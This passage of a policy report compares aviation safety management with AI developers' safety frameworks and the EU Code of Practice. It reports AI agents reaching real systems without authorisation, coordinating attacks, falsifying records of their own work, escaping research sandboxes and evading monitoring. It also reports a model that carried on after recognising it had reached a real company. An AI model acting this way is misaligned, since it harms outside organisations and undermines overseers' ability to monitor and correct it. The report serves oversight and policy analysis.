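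An outside investigation confirms the scale of what happened in July but did not cover the earlier incidents in training. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June onwards, so the account of what staff saw in May comes from the company alone.

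#### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look through the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. These made up three incidents and affected three organisations. The earliest dated from April.

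An outside firm, Irregular, set up the test environment. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Since the models had been told they were offline, they mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. However, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company but carried on, while an unreleased research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

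Anthropic had no capability threshold for cyberattack at the time, having dropped the category in February. Even a well-designed threshold might not have helped, since the models used only basic techniques. The weakness was in the agreement between Anthropic and its contractor about who would make sure the machines were offline. Under Part 5, that agreement would be an interface, and an airline would have to consider it when analysing the system.

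The records already contained the evidence, including passages in which the models reasoned about whether their targets were real. Nobody looked for it until 23 July, and Anthropic identified all three incidents by the next day. The office of US Representative Casar later noted in a letter to Anthropic that the first incident had gone undetected for about three months, and added that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have found the incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed them either.

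Occasional spot checks would probably have missed them too. If staff had read a random 1% of the runs, they would have had about a 6% chance of opening at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 39%, or 55,000 runs. People could not read that many by hand, but software can search every record, much as an airline's software checks every flight. Anthropic's review shows that such a search was feasible. Anthropic later acknowledged in its assessment of the incidents that its auditing before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe, and it has since added tests aimed directly at the behaviour.

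The UK AI Security Institute also runs such tests. On 4 August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In that test, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, but that rate covers only its own cybersecurity tests and may not hold at other companies.

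### Monitoring wherever models run

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning during all reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and all testing with tool access, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra-class models, whose cyber abilities led to the Critical rating in September, the requirement also covers all other work with tools. Anthropic plans to extend its continuous monitoring of test records, include the firms that build its test environments in its checks, and hold those environments to the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

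OpenAI's rule combines the two approaches by requiring continuous monitoring only for models that reach a certain level of capability. This keeps costs down, but the rule does not cover weaker models, and Anthropic's incidents show that a model can enter a poorly protected system without unusual skill. An airline may scale its SMS to its size, but it cannot exclude an aircraft type just because it seems less dangerous.

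Monitors that rely on records of what a model did also face a problem that flight-data analysts do not, because the model can try to alter those records. At Hugging Face, the agents tried to alter the records of their own work because they wrongly expected the test's scoring system to check them. METR found some successful falsification in about 7% of the records it evaluated. All the cases it saw were small, but they are a good reason for developers to keep separate network and security logs that a model under test cannot reach.

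## What happens after a warning

A test score or a monitor's alert reduces risk only if someone acts on it. An if-then commitment specifies that action in advance, while a safety management system (SMS) leaves the choice to managers, who judge whether the risk is acceptable.

Each design still mixes rules with judgement. A developer has to decide whether its model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. An airline's duty to act likewise depends on its managers recognising a new hazard or an ineffective control. In both cases, a company can avoid acting by deciding that the warning does not require action.

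### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the accident partly to failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management at the FAA and the Army.

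The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The jet was about to land on runway 33, whose approach crosses the same stretch of river. A helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below an aeroplane on the normal approach, and the gap was smaller further from the shore. To prevent collisions, controllers relied mainly on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it.

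#### What the records showed

Early in its investigation, the NTSB counted 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aeroplanes near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. These were encounters within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, so many of them posed no immediate danger. When the board's chairwoman presented the final figures to a congressional committee a year later, she gave an average of 390 a month for the same 39 months, or about 15,200 in total (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). Other records covered closer or more alarming events.

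| Record | Period | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data for helicopter Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet, including 348 within 500 feet |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 instructions a month to pilots to take avoiding action, within 10 nautical miles of the airport |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports that described close calls with helicopters |

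Radar data showed that 49% of helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limits at least once, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026).

Before the accident, nobody was responsible for monitoring the number of close encounters, although it was available. The FAA had not used the radar data to track them, and the national programme that pools safety data from airlines and the FAA had not been monitoring the encounter counts or the cockpit instructions.

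#### How the FAA responded

One FAA system automatically flagged risky situations for staff to review. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it produced 874 reports for the area around the airport. The reviewers did not classify any of them as a near mid-air collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls at the time. According to Homendy, the reviewers relied on personal judgement and mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. That was a poor test in Washington, because a helicopter pilot using visual separation could pass very close to an airliner with a controller's permission.

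In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, and a working group of controllers from the airport tower proposed moving Route 4 or removing the section beside the airport. The group repeated the recommendation in later years, but its members recalled getting no explanation of why senior managers had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that the term applied to aircraft moving on the ground and that the chart's specification did not allow it.

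After the accident, the FAA took 44 days to remove that section of Route 4 from its charts, a remedy that had been available for more than a decade.

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control, had its own SMS with a well-documented safety policy. The NTSB concluded that the organisation had many opportunities to identify the risk of a collision, but that it failed to recognise or reduce that risk through its data analysis, safety assurance and risk assessment. Some staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems. The board's formal finding on the cause, which Skores quoted for CNN, included the FAA's failure to regularly review available data and to act on recommendations.

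The companies and military units involved had other reasons for not acting. PSA Airlines, which flew the jet, had an SMS under Part 5 and reviewed its pilots' reports, but it could not see the radar data or the encounter counts. The Army had no flight data monitoring for its helicopters, and pilots in the brigade filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Helicopter crews often did not know they had set off a warning in an airliner's cockpit. When one helicopter operator found out, it changed its procedures.

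Airlines must share such hazards with outside parties, but the FAA's order on local air traffic hazards did not require controllers' managers to involve anyone outside the agency. Exchanging information early could have given the Army and PSA a chance to respond even while the FAA was refusing to move the route.

#### Would a fixed limit have helped?

The NTSB found that the FAA had no standard measure of when two aircraft were too close. It recommended that the FAA define this objectively and create a public database of encounters. With such a measure, the FAA could also have set an alert level and promised, for example, to suspend Route 4 during landings on runway 33 whenever the monthly number of encounters within 500 feet passed a limit. The average in the radar data was 5.6 a month. A limit of three would have forced the FAA either to suspend the route or to explain publicly why it was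 ignoring its own rule.

But a fixed duty also has to be enforced. An FAA order required annual reviews of helicopter charts, but the agency could not produce any record of one for the Washington area. The NTSB believes these reviews would have given the FAA a chance to notice how close Route 4 was to the landing path. Someone could have found this from the published altitudes without counting any encounters.

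The long run of harmless encounters may have made the danger harder to see, because each time a helicopter pilot avoided an airliner, it seemed to confirm that visual separation worked. The NTSB calls the gradual acceptance of a gap between rules and practice "normalisation of deviance", a term from a study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Under an SMS, an organisation's managers decide whether to interpret the 348 encounters as warnings or successes.

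### Boeing's SMS and the door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing.

The problem began with a repair at Boeing, where workers removed the bolts from a door plug so they could open it and reach damaged parts. Another company had built the fuselage and shipped it to Boeing. The National Academies describes the case as a loss of critical knowledge between a supplier and the main manufacturer, and draws the lesson that a manufacturer can contract out parts and labour but keeps the safety risk.

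In its 2025 report, the NTSB blamed Boeing for not giving its factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow its procedure for removing parts. The procedure called for a record of each removal, which would have prompted someone to check the work, but nobody recorded this removal. The NTSB also criticised the FAA because its inspections had not got Boeing to fix repeated failures to follow the same procedure. As in Washington, the people responsible could have examined earlier problems before the accident.

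Boeing had already voluntarily adopted a safety management system, but the NTSB found that the system had not identified and dealt with this risk beforehand. Repeated missing records are typical precursors, which the system was supposed to reveal.

Congress ordered an expert panel after the two 737 MAX crashes. The panel did most of its work before the door plug accident and reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing's SMS documents followed the international and FAA model, but that Boeing had not organised its procedures to ensure that all employees understood their part in them. It also found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture, and doubted whether employees could report problems without risking retaliation.

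Later that year, the FAA required manufacturers such as Boeing to have an SMS. The rule gives the FAA more power to demand corrections, but the panel's findings are a reason not to expect too much from it, because Boeing's documents already looked right. To judge whether the SMS works, an inspector would have to follow individual warnings, such as a missing removal record, and check whether they led to any changes.

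### Promises that companies loosened

An if-then commitment is meant to prevent this kind of drift by settling the response before anyone knows how inconvenient it will be. A company that can rewrite the commitment loses much of that protection.

In May 2025 Anthropic made a small change to its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. There are reasonable arguments for the change, since protecting against people with legitimate access is expensive and difficult, and most attackers are outsiders. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic was about to find out whether it met the standard. Readers of the policy cannot tell whether the company had decided the old requirement was unnecessary or had found that it could not meet it in time.

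OpenAI wrote flexibility into its framework from the start. The April 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

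The case for such a clause is that withholding dangerous help from OpenAI's customers may prevent little harm if that help is already available elsewhere. The clause also requires OpenAI to remain more careful than the other company. But if every careful developer adopted the same clause, the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for all of them, with the others staying only slightly above it. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and nobody outside the company has to agree.

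The largest change came in February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Semafor reported at the time that the original promise to pause when safeguards were inadequate no longer applied if Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic made a serious argument that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would continue and set the pace of development. If the danger comes from the most advanced model anywhere, stopping the second most advanced achieves little. By pausing, Anthropic would also lose revenue, researchers and influence over rules.

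The main objection is that the new condition removes the promise when it would matter most. If two developers are about level, and each will stop only if it is well ahead or the other stops too, neither will stop, even if both believe that pausing together would be best. A close race is also when a company is most tempted to skip precautions. Anthropic would reply that the old promise could not solve this problem either, because one developer pausing would not have made the other pause. Changing the outcome would take an agreement between the developers or a law that binds both.

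Under their commitments, Anthropic and OpenAI both applied heavier safeguards in 2025 as a precaution. Such commitments have worked better at getting companies to add safeguards than at getting them to stop, probably because adding safeguards costs much less. Those who want much stricter rules still argue that the years spent refining these commitments would have been better spent on laws that slow development directly.

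Airlines can't loosen their obligations in the same way, because they can change their own procedures and indicators but not Part 5. Even the FAA had to publish a proposal and respond to comments when it considered replacing one word in the definition of a hazard. A developer's framework has no separate rule-maker, except where a law requires the developer to follow what it has published.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

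OpenAI paused several times while companies were weakening their promises to stop. Most of the pauses followed something its models had done, and only one clearly resulted from a capability threshold.

| When (2026) | What prompted OpenAI | What it held back | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet through tools | None named |
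| From 7 August | Tests that could not rule out a Critical cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Preparedness Framework |
| August | The break-in and the evidence about Astra | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | None named |
| 20 September to 1 October | A research model that gained internet access during training | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | None named |

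#### The threshold pause in August

OpenAI slowed work on Astra on 7 August, following its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had only preliminary results then. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical and was taking the same approach it had used for biology in 2025.

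OpenAI started applying restrictions when it could no longer rule out a Critical rating, more than three weeks before it confirmed one. In this case, a fixed commitment worked as its supporters hope. The company knew in advance that a Critical rating would restrict development, so an uncertain result was enough for it to act.

#### The wider pause in August

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest planned run. It gave two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, and said it wanted time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It cited no clause that required the pause. The Critical rule might explain restrictions on Astra itself, but the company also wrote that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It restarted the largest run on 28 August.

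OpenAI lifted its earlier restrictions on research in a way that resembles safety risk management. After the break-in, it stopped the risky uses as a group, then reviewed each one to decide which could safely resume. It let some restart under the new controls and required further changes to others. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra tasks were still waiting for stronger security. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first, which makes sense because stopping work on safeguards would prolong the pause.

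#### The September pause

Most of what is publicly known about the September pause comes from OpenAI's account, given after the pause ended. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access and had reached an outside company's chatbot. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models and resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later. The company announced this on 23 October.

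During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They succeeded in several ways and found previously unknown software flaws. After the Hugging Face incident, the company had closed many of its internet connections but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and plans to do so until it believes its safeguards are adequate.

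In aviation terms, OpenAI had found that a control was ineffective and analysed the risk again, as Part 5 would have required an airline to do. No comparable rule required this of OpenAI, and it found faults that a capability evaluation would not have tested for.

The decision to resume rested mainly on the company's own assessment. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

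#### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has no capability threshold for this fault, so the fault alone would not have blocked the release under any of the tracked categories. The framework may still have mattered indirectly. If OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, as it had rated GPT-6 Astra, it could not release the model until safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, which is hard to show for a model that ignores limits on its authority. Even so, the decision seems to have depended mostly on a judgement about behaviour, like the one OpenAI got wrong with GPT-4o in 2025.

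These pauses weaken the claim that companies will never stop unless a threshold forces them to. But they were short, and they came when OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny, after a public break-in at another company. They are therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI would do about a warning that only its staff knew of, or one that required it to stop for a year.

### Do the two designs fail in opposite ways?

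Critics of an SMS can point to Washington, where the organisation saw the danger but did not have to act. If-then commitments require a developer to act, but their critics can object that this applies only to the signals it has named. On this view, each design supplies what the other lacks, so combining them should solve both problems.

No threshold covered flattery in GPT-4o, or the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May 2026. A safety management system would have treated both as possible hazards. But in Washington, a fixed limit on close encounters between aircraft would have made it much harder for managers to leave the controllers' proposals unanswered.

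The organisations' actions fit the argument less neatly. The FAA was required to review its helicopter charts every year and could not show that it had. Anthropic had promised to pause and rewrote the promise. OpenAI stopped training in September although it had no stated duty to do so. Whether an organisation acted depended heavily on what it would lose by acting and on who could object if it did nothing. The controllers at the Washington airport could make proposals but could not close a route.

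A combined design would therefore need someone with the power to enforce it, such as a regulator independent of the organisation concerned. In Washington, the office that supervised air traffic control belonged to the agency that ran it, and the route changed only after an accident and an outside investigation. A useful outside reviewer of an AI developer would have to see the warnings themselves, including those the company had dismissed, and check any fixes before work resumed.

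OpenAI's new monitoring procedure partly combines the designs. Software examines the internal activity of models as they work and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these identify a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

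The response is fixed in advance, as in an if-then commitment, but the trigger is something a model does, so nobody has to show that the model has reached a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's procedure, the people who want work to continue also have to show that it is safe, and the work stops if they run out of time, whereas the Washington controllers had to persuade their managers that Route 4 was dangerous. Such a rule might have stopped the cybersecurity test that OpenAI's responders let continue after the alert in June 2026.

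A rule of this kind only works if false alarms are fairly rare. Suppose a monitor examines 100,000 sessions a day and wrongly raises a top-priority alert in one in every 1,000. Staff would get 100 false alerts a day, which would take 50 hours to clear at half an hour each. They would either pause a large amount of harmless research or start dismissing alerts without proper checks. The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss more real violations.

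Air traffic controllers' radar system warns them when two aircraft may collide, and researchers estimate that 81% to 87% of these warnings are a nuisance. In the half hour before the Washington collision, the alert was audible behind 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. It sounded again shortly before the aircraft collided, and about six seconds later the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet. They said they could, and he again allowed them to keep clear of it by sight. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make the alerts reflect how serious each conflict is, so that controllers can tell which ones are urgent.

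## What the EU Code of Practice requires over a model's life

A company that signs the Code agrees to keep looking for new risks while it develops a model and for as long as the model is on the market. It also agrees to decide at certain points whether the model's risks are acceptable, and to go ahead only if they are. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides this work into a continuous process that relies on quick checks and monitoring, and a full assessment that the company must finish before release and repeat when something undermines its conclusions.

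Both processes cover only systemic risks. The AI Act defines these as risks that are specific to the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on a model.

### The continuous process

Under Measure 1.2, a company draws on evaluations at trigger points, monitoring after release, and information about serious incidents.

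The company chooses its own trigger points, starting during development, and must describe and justify them in its frontier safety framework. It can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, number of people with access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it works) or affordances (such as the tools a model can operate). For example, a company might run an automated set of cyberattack tasks every month and whenever it gives the model a new tool. These evaluations can be much lighter than those in the full assessment.

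Triggers based on tools or inference compute could catch improvements that a schedule tied to training would miss, such as the extra reasoning used in the Hugging Face break-in.

Measure 3.5 covers monitoring from release until the company withdraws the model. It lists 11 methods that a company must consider but does not have to use. They include collecting user feedback, paying outsiders who find faults, searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and analysing usage records in ways that protect privacy. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), a German trade report, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that studying how people use a model can be part of this monitoring and inform the risk assessment.

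Some duties under Measure 3.5 are firmer. A company that builds its own products on the model must monitor the model inside those products. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, which lets them see abilities that safeguards would hide. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and it normally cannot hold back their findings for more than 30 business days.

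For serious incidents, Commitment 9 sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

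These periods start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so they don't speed up discovery. Anthropic took about three months to discover the first of its models' break-ins. The Code tries to shorten such delays by requiring companies to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report a problem.

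If these results warrant it, the company must broaden or deepen its assessment, or carry out the full one. The Code sets no level at which this duty begins, so a signatory must judge for itself whether a slightly worse score at a trigger point matters. It could write a rule into its own framework like the one in ICAO's 2013 manual, which required an airline to investigate after three high months in a row.

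### The full assessment

The full assessment has four steps, and the company may reuse any earlier work that still fits the model's risks.

Every company must first identify the risks, including four that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It must also draw up its own list, starting from possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The list must reflect what the company has learned from monitoring, serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

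The company then analyses each risk. It gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as research, past incidents and forecasts, and evaluates the model. The evaluations must include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. The company uses this evidence to work out how harm might occur and to estimate its probability and severity.

Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code, counts its requirement for risk modelling and estimation as a major advance in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Companies had typically compared test scores with capability thresholds. The requirement is still modest, because a company may express its estimate in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Two companies could therefore describe the same danger differently without either making an error that an outsider could identify.

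Next the company decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and starts again from risk identification. The Code requires this repetition because a new safeguard may fail or cause new problems. Airlines must assess proposed controls in much the same way.

In the Model Report, the company must explain these decisions to the AI Office, justify why the risks are acceptable, and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the company has grounds to reassess the model. If Boeing had been under a similar rule and had recognised that it was assuming pilots would react quickly to MCAS, it would have had to record that assumption and revisit it when a crew struggled.

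Under Measure 7.6, a company must also update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". Examples are a material change in the model's abilities or behaviour, a new kind of use, a serious incident or near miss, and better evaluation methods that suggest the earlier assessment was wrong. The company must redo the full assessment for each such update.

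### One year in the life of a model

Suppose an invented company releases its first model under the Code on 1 March 2027. The table follows it for a year.

| Date | What happens | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2027 | It notifies the Commission that the model falls under the Act's rules on systemic risk | Confirm its framework within four weeks, and at least two weeks before release |
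| 15 February | Two weeks remain before release | Have the framework confirmed, and give the AI Office access to it by 22 February |
| 1 March | It releases the model | Finish the full assessment beforehand and give the AI Office the Model Report |
| 14 June | It lets the model operate a web browser | Repeat the full assessment and update the report beforehand |
| 1 September | Six months have passed since release | Have given the AI Office an updated report, which the June update already provides |
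| 1 October | It learns that criminals used the model to break into an insurer's network | Send a first report by 6 October |
| 12 November | It finishes correcting the problem | Have sent a further report by 3 November, and send a final one by 11 January 2028 |
| 11 December | Six months have passed since it sent the June update | Give the AI Office another updated report, unless it has sent one since June |
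| 1 March 2028 | A year has passed since release | Assess the framework, if it has not had to do so sooner |

The two deadlines for the framework can be far apart. This company notified the Commission only five weeks before release, so the deadline of two weeks before release came first. A company that notifies the Commission halfway through a long training run would have to confirm its framework months before release.

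The company can deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late, here until 22 March, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. It must still promptly send an interim report that explains why the risks are acceptable and includes any information about material changes in the wider risks from AI. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail in their reports.

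Adding the browser tool is a deliberate change by the company. The Code lists access to an additional tool as an example of a material change, because a model that can click through websites may be able to do harm that it could previously only describe. The company therefore has to finish the new assessment before customers get the tool. It need not repeat its work on, say, biological weapons if the browser does not affect that risk, but it should look closely at cyberattacks and at instructions hidden in web pages.

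The table assumes that the six months restart with each update, which is the natural reading of Measure 7.6. Regular updates are required only if the model is among the company's most capable on the market. Even then, the company need not update the report if the model's abilities, behaviour and affordances have not changed since the last one, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if it considers the model "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for every risk it has identified.

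In October the company may not yet know exactly how the criminals used its model. The first report has to cover what the company knows about the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in those events, and the company's response. The root cause analysis can come later. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution.

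Suppose the investigation shows that the criminals divided the attack into many harmless-looking requests, which the company's filters judged one at a time. The filters then failed as a control, and the company has a strong reason to reassess the cyber risk and update the Model Report. The Code requires it to do this within "a reasonable amount of time" but doesn't set a number of days, and Part 5 is no more precise about how soon an airline must finish a new analysis. If the company sends the new report in November, it also meets the December deadline.

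The same incident could bring forward the framework assessment, which is due every 12 months or as soon as the company has reasonable grounds to believe its framework is no longer adequate. The company must assess whether the framework suits its models now and will suit them over the next 12 months. It must also list and explain any occasions when it did not follow the framework, with a plan if the same thing could happen again. A review after the October breach might find that the company's trigger points all concerned new abilities, while the criminals had used an old ability in a new way.

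### Which parts still depend on thresholds

The Code still uses the if-then commitment for decisions. Under Measure 4.1, a company must define systemic risk tiers for each of the four risks that every signatory considers. The tiers must be measurable and refer to model capabilities, but the company can add other metrics, such as risk estimates or a model's tendency to behave in a certain way. For other systemic risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

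At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached, so a company whose model reaches its top tier has to write a higher one. For example, OpenAI's two cyber levels alone would not meet Measure 4.1 for GPT-6 Astra, which has reached the higher of the two.

The company must also describe in general terms which safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. It gives the company's managers and the AI Office some notice of when stronger safeguards will be necessary.

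When the company applies its tiers, it must include a safety margin to allow for later improvements to the model, tests that miss some of its abilities, and people getting round the safeguards. The company chooses both the size of the margin and the trigger points for testing. These choices should depend on each other, because a model can change more between tests when the company tests less often. A regulator reading a framework would therefore have to check both together.

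Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must take steps that may include withholding the model, restricting access, or recalling a model already on the market, and then assess the risks again. Because the measure covers development as well as release, it reaches further than company rules that require safeguards only before deployment.

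CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that setting the criteria beforehand prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. The Code makes such adjustments harder to hide but does not rule them out. A company can update its framework at any time if it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new text within five business days of confirming the update. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before a release in May 2025. Under this rule, the AI Office would have received the explanation at about the time the model came out.

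Companies might also argue that a risky model is acceptable because rivals already sell something similar. According to the German trade report, the AI Office told signatories at their July 2026 meeting that clauses based on this argument are limited to exceptional circumstances and must meet strict requirements for evidence and procedure. OpenAI's 2025 framework contains such a clause. If the Commission enforces the AI Office's position, it would be harder for the least careful developer to set the standard for everyone else.

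### The Code and Part 5 side by side

The table sets the Code's measures beside the eCFR text of Part 5.

| Subject | Part 5 | The Code | How close they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The organisation's operations, products and services, with their interfaces | Models with systemic risk, with the systems and tools that affect those risks | The Code is narrower |
| Dangers to look for | Anything that could foreseeably contribute to an aircraft accident or incident | Four specified risks, and any other systemic risk the company identifies | The Code is narrower |
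| When to analyse risk | For new or revised systems, new procedures, new hazards and ineffective controls | Before release, and when evidence undermines the justification | Close |
| Acceptable risk | The company defines a process for deciding | The company defines measurable tiers and justifies them | Close, with more detail in the Code |
| Monitoring | Eight required sources of information | Trigger points, incident tracking and a choice of monitoring methods | Partial |
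| Employees' reports | A confidential system that protects people from reprisal | Reporting channels as one sign of a healthy risk culture | Gap in the Code |
| Warnings to others | Notice to outside parties that could address a hazard | Reports to authorities about serious incidents | Gap in the Code |
| Independent testing | No general duty | Outside evaluators before and after release, with exceptions | Gap in Part 5 |
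| Responsibility | One accountable executive with final authority over money and staff | Oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, spread across the organisation | Partial |
| Regular review | Assessments with no set interval | A framework assessment at least every 12 months | The Code is more definite |
| Training | Required for everyone with a role in the SMS | No general duty | Gap in the Code |

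In aviation, the accountable executive remains responsible for safety whatever other jobs that person holds. The Code offers companies a standard way to meet Measure 8.1, in which the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. That separation could help that executive resist pressure to release a model, but it also means more people can each believe that someone else has final responsibility.

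The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how the Code's rules on responsibility, resources and risk culture reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. It focuses mainly on how companies should interpret those rules, especially Measure 8.1, where clarification is most needed. The Commission published the report more than a year after the Code, so companies that signed early had to work out the duties for themselves.

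The most important gap concerns employees' reports. Part 5 requires a confidential reporting system. The Code asks a company to promote a healthy risk culture, and gives reporting channels that people use and surveys in which staff feel able to raise concerns only as examples. A company could point to other examples on the list, such as clear communication from its leaders. EU whistleblower law also applies, but it protects people who report breaches of law, whereas under Part 5 a mechanic can report a worn tool. The chairs who led the drafting recognized part of this problem in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, where they asked the AI Office to open its own whistleblower channel and to give whistleblowers rights equal to those they have in member states.

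Outside evaluators can partly make up for this because they are freer than most employees to publish awkward findings. But they have access to the model and seldom to internal meetings, so they would struggle to learn that a team ignored an alert or that nobody had checked whether a test machine was offline.

### Is it a safety management system?

Whether the Code amounts to an SMS depends partly on what counts as a cycle. Papadatos and CSET both describe a company repeatedly identifying risks, analysing them, and adding safeguards until the risks are acceptable. A company could do all of that before release and never look at the model again, so this loop alone would not make the Code resemble aviation safety management.

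Under the Code, a company must use its monitoring data and incident reports when it identifies risks, so what it learns from customers can change its list of risks. In aviation, Part 5 similarly feeds findings from safety assurance back into safety risk management. CSET also stresses that risk management under the Code continues over the model's whole life.

Near misses are the Code's closest equivalent to precursors. Even when nobody has been harmed, a near miss can be a reason to reassess a model, revise its report or review the whole framework. A company that found its agents on the internet during a supposedly offline test would have good reason to treat this as a near miss. It would not have to tell the AI Office immediately, because the reporting deadlines apply only to serious incidents. If a serious incident occurred later, the report on it should include any pattern of near misses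 connected with it.

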